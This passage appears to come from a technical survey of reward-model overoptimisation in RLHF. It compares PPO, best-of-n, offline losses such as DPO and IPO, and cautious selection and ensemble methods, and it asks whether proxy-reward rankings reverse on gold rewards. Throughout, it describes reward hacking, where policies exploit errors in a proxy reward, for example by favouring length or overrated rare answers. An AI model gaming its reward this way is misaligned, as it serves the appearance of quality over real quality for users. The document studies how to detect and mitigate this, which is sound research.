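As in the earlier comparison of PPO with best-of-n, the cause could be the relation between proxy score and average gold reward, or a shift towards answers that are worse but have the same proxy score. We can't tell which from the two curves alone.

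The penalty still affects the gold reward if a developer stops every run at the same proxy reward. A penalised run reaches that proxy reward at a lower KL than an unpenalised one, and in this experiment the gold reward depended only on KL. The penalised run therefore ends with a lower gold reward if both runs stop before the gold peak, and a higher one if both stop after it.

Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default hyperparameters, and their warning that the result could be sensitive to these settings applies here too. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

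Not every proxy lead in their experiments was empty. At small KL, best-of-n was ahead of PPO on both rewards.

### Online and offline training on the same preferences

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared two methods that use the same preference data but don't share a reward model. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. For each dataset, they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel all the pairs.

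The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to evaluate the policy's new answers during training.

Both methods used the same loss, called IPO (identity preference optimisation). For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, let

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

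ρ is positive if training has raised the winner's probability by a larger factor than the loser's. Up to a choice of constants, IPO minimises the average of $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, which pushes ρ towards 1/β. The two methods therefore differ only in where the pairs come from.

Tang and colleagues measured each policy's gold win rate against a policy trained online with the gold model's preferences. The online method had the higher win rate at most levels of KL and the higher peak on all four datasets. Its lead at the peak was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

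The offline method did worse despite its wider sweep of settings, which covered three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths.

The main comparison plots only the gold win rate, so it doesn't show whether the proxy would have ranked the methods in the same order. Tang and colleagues also measured how well each policy classifies the training pairs, using the sign of ρ as its prediction of which answer wins. The offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies were right slightly less than 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better answers than the offline ones. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

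The model that classified the fixed set of pairs more accurately thus wrote answers with a lower gold reward. This reverses the models' ranking on the offline training task, although accuracy on those pairs isn't a proxy reward for newly written answers.

A policy can classify a pair correctly without improving its answers. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner and the loser a probability of 0.10 each, and training lowers these to 0.05 and 0.01. Then ρ is log 5, or about 1.6, so the policy ranks the pair correctly. But 0.14 of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair, which may be good or bad. In the experiments, the winning answers also became less likely during training, most of all in the offline runs.

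Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the online method's lead:

- **More varied data.** They saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained offline on them. This helped little except on Chatbot Arena, where the offline method came close to the online one.
- **Better answers in the data.** They trained offline on pairs written by the final online policy and labelled by the gold model. The result was only slightly better than the starting policy.
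- **The form of the loss.** They replaced IPO with ordinary training on the winner of each pair. The online method kept its lead except on Chatbot Arena, where the offline method caught up and was slightly ahead at high KL.
- **Model size.** With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed, but slowly.

Data close to the starting policy helped offline training most. Pairs with at least one answer from that policy worked better than pairs of stronger answers further from it.

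The exceptions on Chatbot Arena suggest that the online lead depends on the task. Tang and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear gain from online training in some conditions, such as when the offline data already contains the highest-reward answers.

### Different offline losses and their overoptimisation

If the data stay fixed, changing the loss makes much less difference. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat offline training as a classification problem in which the policy must identify the winner of each pair. A standard classification loss f then gives a training method that minimises the average of f(βρ). DPO, IPO and SLiC (another offline method) are examples, and the paper adds three more.

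| Loss | f(z) | Existing method | Curvature ratio at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | DPO | 0.5 |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | IPO | 1 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-z)$ | SLiC | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | None | 1 |
| Truncated squared | $(\max(0,1-z))^2$ | None | 1 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | None | 0.5 |

The last column helps to compare the losses at the same β. Near the reference policy, ρ is small and the loss is approximately

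$$f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

The second term pushes the policy towards the preferred responses, and the third keeps it close to the reference. The strength of the third term relative to the second is β times the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, so DPO needs about twice IPO's β to get the same relative strength.

The main experiment again used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold standard, this time on summarisation alone. Tang and colleagues trained with each of six losses for 20,000 steps, at many values of β and two learning rates, and evaluated checkpoints every 2,000 steps. All six losses reached similar peak win rates at a similar KL. The squared and truncated squared losses peaked at a β of about 1, while most of the others peaked at about 10.

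The same β gave different KLs for different losses. At large β, the squared losses stayed closer to the reference than the others did, so a comparison at one shared β could have shown a clear winner that disappears after tuning. The curvature ratio explains only part of this difference in KL, because the shape of f far from zero matters too. The exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss, but at large β its KL was closer to that of the logistic loss.

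A second test used a different judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model, on 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. The paper reports no proxy ranking, and the six losses share only their preference data, so these near-ties on the gold standard do not show whether a proxy lead carries over.

All six losses eventually overoptimised. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that Rafailov and other researchers studied this decline in 2024 for DPO, IPO and SLiC. With each method, performance fell once KL passed a certain point. The decline appeared across model sizes and was often clearer in smaller models, and a penalty on answer length did not prevent it. Rafailov and colleagues attributed it to the fixed dataset, which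 covers only some answers, so the loss can raise the probability of answers that nobody has compared. These results answer the question that the original DPO experiments left open about a slight late drop in quality.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the term that should keep the policy near the reference. The gradient of ρ² points in the same direction as the gradient of KL when averaged over pairs from the current policy, but not when averaged over old pairs from the reference policy, so the term restrains the policy less as it moves away from the reference.

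Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by the importance weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

with an upper limit so that a few pairs can't dominate training. This makes old pairs count roughly as often as the current policy would produce them. In the invented example above, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, so the weight is 0.05 and the pair loses 95% of its influence. Further training on that pair would then do little to push both answers' probabilities even lower.

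Nguyen and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on summaries labelled by a gold reward model and plotted gold win rate against the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. With weak regularisation (β = 0.01), DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse. IS-DPO stopped moving away from the reference model at about 30 nats and did not show this decline. With β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and reached a higher win rate.

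GPT-4 and a reward model trained on preference data judged the dialogue answers. The comparison included RPO (which adds ordinary supervised training to DPO), Length-DPO (which penalises long answers) and χPO (which uses a stronger penalty on distance from the reference model). The win rates are against the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

| Method | Win rate by reward model | Win rate by GPT-4 |
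|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| Length-DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

IS-DPO came first with both judges. Length-DPO beat DPO by 2.1 percentage points according to the reward model, but lost to it by 13.1 according to GPT-4. This large disagreement isn't a clean reversal of a proxy ranking, because neither method had optimised that reward model and the table doesn't compare them at equal KL. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, that alone could produce the disagreement.

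### Best-of-n against cautious selection

Comparing best-of-n with more cautious rules for choosing among the same answers gives clearer reversals. No other rule can beat best-of-n on the proxy when both choose from the same answers. If a cautious rule has a lower expected proxy reward but a higher expected gold reward, the ranking has reversed at equal n.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The proxy was the OASST reward model, and the gold reward was whether the answer was correct. They repeated the test with several reference models. As n grew, best-of-n kept finding answers with high proxy rewards, but its accuracy rose and then fell. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, stopped raising the proxy reward beyond a certain n, and its accuracy did not fall. Khalaf and colleagues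 later found a similar reversal at equal n with their softer version of best-of-n.

InferenceTimePessimism penalises the χ² divergence, which is the reference policy's average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$. This divergence grows very quickly when a policy makes rare answers much more likely. If the penalty is c/2 times the divergence, setting the derivative to zero shows that the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by

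$$\frac{\max(0,\ r(y)-\lambda)}{c},$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers that score below λ get no weight, and above λ the weight rises only in a straight line, whereas in the tilted policy it rises exponentially. Huang and colleagues approximate this policy by rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its weight. Extra draws make the approximation more accurate but don't make the selection more extreme.

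The cautious rule stays closer to the reference as n grows, so equal n doesn't mean equal KL. The earlier five-answer example allows a comparison at equal KL, since the χ² policy with λ = 0.395 has a KL of 1.11 nats, the same as best-of-8.

| Policy at 1.11 nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Probability of the overrated answer e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 0.778 | 0.666 | 5.5% |
| Best-of-8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 3.9% |
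| χ² policy | 0.771 | 0.723 | 2.9% |

The gold ranking is the reverse of the proxy ranking. The χ² policy never returns the worthless answer a, and it raises the probability of the overrated answer e less than the other two do. This result depends on where the proxy's errors are. If the answers with the highest proxy scores had also been the best, raising their probability less would have lowered the gold reward.

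Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on every selection method. They measure the proxy's quality by ε², its average squared error on answers from the reference policy. For a better policy π* that the method tries to match, they measure coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A policy that returns only the best sixteenth of the reference answers has C = 16. For any selection method and any achievable limit on C of at least 16, some combination of gold reward, proxy and π* makes the method fall short of π* by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With C = 16 and a typical error ε of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.1. InferenceTimePessimism provably achieves the best possible guarantee of this kind, up to constant factors, but best-of-n in general does not, even with the best choice of n.

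One of the paper's co-authors later questioned how much this matters in practice. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the cautious method or needed fewer draws. They reanalyse the problem with different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
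|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected gold reward | Gold win rate against the reference policy |
| Measure of proxy error | Average squared error | How often the proxy and gold reward disagree about a pair |
| Measure of distance to the better policy | Coverage C, closely related to χ² | Excess of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over a chosen limit |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
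| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can exploit proxy errors | Can exploit proxy errors |

The choice of success measure matters most when a few rare answers are much better than the rest. If the proxy scores an answer with a reward of 100 too low when most answers have a reward of 1, the expected reward can fall a lot. A win rate counts that answer as one win, the same as an answer with a reward of 2. The proofs that best-of-n does badly on expected reward rely on such rare, high-reward answers.

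Sriraman and Block, like Gui and colleagues, prefer win rate because preference judgments show only which answer is better. Their measure of proxy error also ignores changes of scale, unlike squared error. Doubling all the proxy scores can greatly increase the squared error but leaves best-of-n's choices unchanged.

Their upper bound on best-of-n's shortfall has two parts. The first is the product of n, the rate at which the proxy and gold rewards disagree, and a logarithm. It grows with n because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely, including one the proxy gets wrong. The second part shrinks with n because more draws make it easier to find answers as good as those of π*. A well-chosen n balances the two parts.

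The dispute does not affect GSM8K, because its answers are either right or wrong, which makes expected reward and win rate equivalent up to a constant factor. Both papers conclude that, in this case, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen and can fail when n is too large. The reversal on GSM8K therefore still holds, but a developer with enough gold scores to choose n could avoid the decline without changing the method.

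Sriraman and Block propose a simpler cautious rule for increasing N safely, which draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M by proxy score. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. Increasing N then makes the cutoff for the top tenth more precise without favouring the most extreme answers above it. They prove that the rule's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, and that the χ² method can do far worse on win rate.

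The rule also needs more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy win rate. An answer from the top tenth beats a reference answer on the proxy 95% of the time, at a KL of log 10, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-19 also wins 95% of the time, at about 2.00 nats. At equal KL, best-of-n would therefore look better to a developer who has only the proxy. The cautious rule is worth using only if the very top of the proxy's ranking is unreliable, and finding that out requires gold scores. M also needs tuning, as n does in best-of-n.

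### Unreliable updates in policy-gradient training

The same caution can be part of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) modifies Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, Dr.GRPO samples K answers and computes each answer's advantage $A_j$, its proxy reward minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the proxy reward gives an advantage the wrong sign, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

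Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features $h_j$ by a list of weights and adds up the results. The smallest change in those weights that would bring the advantage to zero has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. SignCert-PO then replaces the advantage with

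$$\tilde A_j = A_j\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right).$$

Suppose an answer has an advantage of 0.2 and its features lie a distance of 2 from the average, so Δ is 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the advantage falls to 0.1. With ε = 0.15, it falls to −0.1, and training makes the answer less likely. The method sets ε to reverse the sign of the advantage for a chosen fraction of each batch.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The gold standard was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller models and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. The table gives the trained models' gold win rates against human-written answers. AdvPO is an earlier method that also corrects for uncertainty in a single reward model, but it needs that model's training data.

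| Task and model | Before training | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

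SignCert-PO was ahead in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Dr.GRPO led by less than a point, and BSPO, which also changes how the reward model learns, beat both with 78.3%. The lead for Qwen 3B summaries is smaller than the variation between Dr.GRPO's training runs. On AlpacaFarm, Dr.GRPO made both models worse than before training.

Ono and colleagues also plotted the proxy and gold rewards against KL for summarisation. Dr.GRPO's proxy reward kept rising while its gold reward collapsed, and the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%. With SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed around 60%, and the policy reached a similar or better gold reward at a much lower KL. Ono and colleagues compared the two methods on gold reward but didn't say which had the higher proxy reward at equal KL. Their results are therefore strong evidence that Dr.GRPO overoptimised, but weaker evidence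 that the methods' ranking reversed between the proxy and gold rewards.

Stopping Dr.GRPO early would not have closed the gap. Its gold reward peaked at around 100 nats, and even that peak was below SignCert-PO's gold reward at the end of training. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a KL penalty gave no higher gold reward than early stopping would have.

SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, both methods' gold rewards collapsed. With 0.005 or 0.01, SignCert-PO ended with the higher gold reward and win rate. These results compare runs at the end of training, so they are compatible with the finding that a KL penalty doesn't change the curve of gold reward against KL. A weak penalty may let a run continue too far along the same curve.

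Ono and colleagues used gold win rates to choose every method's hyperparameters, which a developer with only the proxy couldn't do. But SignCert-PO's advantage over Dr.GRPO held at all three group sizes. With groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers, SignCert-PO won 54.7%, 60.0% and 57.4% of its comparisons on Pythia 1B summaries, while Dr.GRPO won 26.2%, 21.0% and 23.2%.

The amount of data used to train the proxy mattered more. SignCert-PO's lead was largest when the proxy was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and it narrowed as the data grew. Beyond about a million comparisons, the proxy began to overfit, and both methods got worse.

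## Experiments comparing reward models

Researchers can also keep the optimiser fixed and change the proxy by training the reward model on different data, using a different loss or combining several reward models. Each method then optimises a different proxy, so their proxy reward curves no longer measure the same quantity.

### Why proxy scores from different reward models don't compare

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1 always means a predicted 73% chance of winning. A lead therefore measures a reward model's confidence, which depends on how the labels were prepared, so leads from two models may not be comparable. Suppose three of four annotators prefer one answer to another. If the training data records the 75% share, the loss is lowest at a lead of log 3, or about 1.10. If it records only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. In *Variance-aware Reward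 Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models both ways and found larger leads with majority labels.

Some reward models' scores have no fixed unit. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference in means relative to the combined spread. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Pairwise preferences therefore can't determine whether the model's scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

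A common remedy is to normalise the scores, for example by giving each proxy a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's answers. This removes the arbitrary units, but a higher normalised curve still doesn't mean better answers. Three proxies can rank all the answers to a prompt identically but space their scores differently. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it returns the same answers under all three, with the same gold reward, even though their normalised proxy gains can differ widely.

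| Distribution of proxy scores | Gain at best-of-8 | Gain at best-of-405 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.35 | 1.72 |
| Normal | 1.42 | 2.97 |
| Exponential | 1.72 | 5.58 |

At n = 405, the exponential proxy appears to gain three times as much as the uniform one only because its top scores are more spread out.

Only the gold curves can therefore be compared directly. This is easy with best-of-n, because its KL depends on n and not on the reward model as long as no scores tie, so two reward models compared at equal n are also at equal KL. For trained policies, the KL has to be measured. Any ranking reversal between reward models also depends partly on the choice of normalisation, because it determines which proxy curve is higher.

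### The highest proxy curve with the lowest gold curve

The clearest reversal comes from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward model, BNRM, scores an answer by adding up many factors:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly the answer shows factor k, and $\Phi_k$ is a weight that is the same for all answers. BNRM treats both as uncertain, and training pulls most of them towards zero unless the preference data supports larger values. The aim is to drop features, such as length, that often accompany good answers without making them good.

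Duan and colleagues compared BNRM with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model and a third model in best-of-n. They built the reward models on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and trained them on 40,000 comparisons from the public Unified-Feedback collection. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. For 1,000 prompts, they raised n from 1 to 405 (about 5 nats) and normalised the scores so that every curve started at 0.

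All three proxy rewards rose with n. The Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy reward but the lowest gold reward, and BNRM had the highest gold reward. Duan and colleagues plot the curves but don't state the size of the gap when discussing them. They describe this ordering only for Gemma-2-2B, although they ran the same test with the older Gemma-2B.

The Bradley–Terry model's lead on the proxy reward means little, because normalised gains can differ widely between proxies that choose identical answers. The gold result doesn't depend on the proxy scale, and it shows that BNRM selected answers that the gold model scored higher. The gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, which affects how far its scores can be trusted.

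A developer without gold scores could still have made the right choice by comparing the models' accuracy on held-out preferences, which was 77.2% for BNRM and 74.5% for the Bradley–Terry model.

Answer length may explain part of the difference. On a benchmark whose worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, Bradley–Terry scores correlated with length at 0.488, compared with 0.123 for BNRM scores. These figures come from Gemma-2B models scoring benchmark answers, so length is a plausible but unproven cause of the best-of-n result.

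### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy is a less reliable guide when a policy is trained on the proxy. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these gaps through reward variance, the variance of the proxy's scores across the current policy's answers to a prompt.

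Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so best-of-n picks the same answer with either model. In policy-gradient training, the advantages (scores minus the current average) start at ±0.5 under the first model and ±0.01 under the second. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, training with the second model takes 50 times as long to reach any given probability of the good answer.

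Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models. The time needed to raise any reward, including the gold reward, by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the proxy's average variance under the initial policy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, so they put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

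In their first experiment, they used ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many came from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. A sixth proxy kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
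|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy against each reward for six epochs with RLOO, an algorithm similar to PPO that uses less compute. Although the squeezed proxy ranked every pair correctly, training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned proxies even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned proxies and could fall.

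After one epoch, a proxy's variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that gain, at 0.94. These correlations are based on six proxies, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

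A large proxy gain was thus mostly a sign of high variance. A second experiment, with four public reward models, showed that whether it also meant a large gold gain depended on accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scoring 65.4 against 90.9 for the best. It had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest proxy gain, but its gold gain was not correspondingly large. The most accurate model did not always produce the largest gold gain either, and which model did so depended on the initial policy.

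Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, which explains why no single reward model came first for every policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers that one policy tends to produce, but nearly the same score to all of another policy's answers. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't show this difference.

These comparisons hold training time fixed. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL. A high-variance proxy can therefore have a higher gold reward after one epoch but a lower one at equal KL. A developer who can train for longer and wants the policy to stay close to the reference has more reason to choose the accurate proxy.

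### Errors that speed up training

If a proxy can outperform the gold reward for a while, some of its errors may be useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, and training changes that weight at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The weight of a likely answer of middling quality can therefore grow faster than that of a rare excellent one.

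Their simulation gives the best answer a gold reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. As an invented example, suppose the initial policy gives the best answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 45% of the time. The average gold reward is −0.09, so the best answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1.09, or 0.055. The mediocre answer's weight grows at 0.45 × 0.89, or 0.40, about seven times as fast. Training on the gold reward can then concentrate the policy on the mediocre answer and stall there.

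If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average proxy reward is −0.90, and the best answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre answer's weight shrinks. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Their analysis sorts proxy errors by their effect on training:

- **Harmful.** The proxy scores a bad answer above the best one, which can lead to overoptimisation. A middling score for a bad but common answer can also do harm, because the policy may stall on it.
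- **Benign.** The error concerns an answer that the initial policy almost never gives, or the proxy scores the answer below the policy's initial average. Neither kind of answer usually gains probability.
- **Beneficial.** The proxy gives a low score to a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one.

The benign category doesn't apply to best-of-n with a large n, which can sample a very rare answer and return it if the proxy overrates it. In the earlier five-answer example, best-of-32 returned the rare answer e often enough to lower the gold reward sharply. The proof for rare answers also covers only a limited training time, and an overrated answer may become common if training continues.

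Shang and colleagues used the categories to build a better accuracy score for reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a worse answer outscores a better one. Their version doesn't count the error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to reinforce that answer. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with ArmoRM again as the gold reward. The new score usually predicted the gold gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gold gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

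The same reasoning applies to hand-written rewards. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy two formatting constraints. One proxy gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In other cases, training succeeded only with partial credit.

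### Rankings that change between best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n and policy training use different information from the proxy, so a test with one may not predict the result with the other. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, although training a policy with the same model can be very slow.

Fang and colleagues observed a change of this kind with three standard reward models, all trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several human votes per comparison. Two were Bradley–Terry models, one that learned from the share of votes and one that learned from the majority's choice. The third was a Gaussian model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, provided the gold reward.

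The three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n on 500 prompts. During PPO, the gold reward fell quickly under the majority-vote and Gaussian models but not under the vote-share model. A developer who had compared them only with best-of-n, even using gold scores, would have had little reason to choose the vote-share model, which did best in PPO.

Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, but the scale of the scores may have contributed. Majority labels produce larger score differences between responses. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the size of these differences doesn't affect it, but PPO makes larger updates when they are larger, unless the scores are rescaled. A policy trained on larger differences could therefore be further from the reference at the same training step. Comparing the gold curves at equal KL would show whether the majority-vote model produces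 lower gold reward at the same distance from the reference or only moves the policy away faster.

Accuracy benchmarks didn't show which of the three reward models was best either. On RewardBench, the vote-share model was the least accurate, at 71.7%, compared with 73.2% for the Gaussian model and 75.9% for the majority-vote model. But it was the most accurate on PPE-P, another benchmark of human preferences, at 59.3%, compared with 57.7% for the Gaussian model and 57.1% for the majority-vote model.

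Fang and colleagues' method adds a label to each answer that places it in one of three quality bands. The two boundaries between the bands fix the zero point and the unit of the Gaussian model's scores. Versions of this method beat all three standard models in best-of-n and stayed stable in PPO. Selecting answers by a cautious score, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, further improved the gold reward in best-of-n. The extra labels came from a stronger reward model or a large language model, so part of the improvement may come from the added information.

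BNRM's lead in best-of-n also did not produce a uniform gain in PPO. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against a larger version of BNRM and measured their accuracy on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over the starting models, but the individual scores in their table give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain came from a trivia test and a reading test. For the other policy, four of the five competing methods averaged higher than BNRM.

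### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An older approach keeps the standard reward model but trains several copies and distrusts answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ensembles of five. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of one answer:

- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest of them
- the variance-penalised score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

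The invented scores below show how the three differ.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 2.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

One model rates B far too highly, which is enough to raise B's mean score above A's, but A still ranks higher on both cautious scores.

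An answer's worst-case score can never exceed its mean score. When both rules choose from the same answers, the worst-case proxy curve therefore can't lie above the mean curve, even if the worst-case rule selects better answers. Before any normalisation, the height of a proxy curve here reflects the formula used, not the quality of the selected answers.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws and proxies of 44 million parameters, all three ensemble rules beat the average single reward model on the gold reward. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher when 25% of the labels were flipped. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by either of the two cautious rules did not.

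In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation and ended with a much lower gold reward. The gains from ensembles persisted with larger reward models and more data.

Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members make. Split each model's score into the gold reward G, an error c that all the models share, and an error $e_i$ of its own:

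$$R_i(y) = G(y) + c(y) + e_i(y).$$

Taking the mean reduces the separate errors, and the cautious rules penalise answers for which those errors differ. But c raises every model's score equally, so it leaves the variance unchanged and raises the worst-case score by c. If answer C in the table is bad and all five models overrate it, every rule selects it.

In this experiment, Coste and colleagues trained all five ensemble members on identical data from the same pretrained model. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the last layer. If the data makes longer answers look better, all five members can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

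### Retraining the proxy on the policy's new answers

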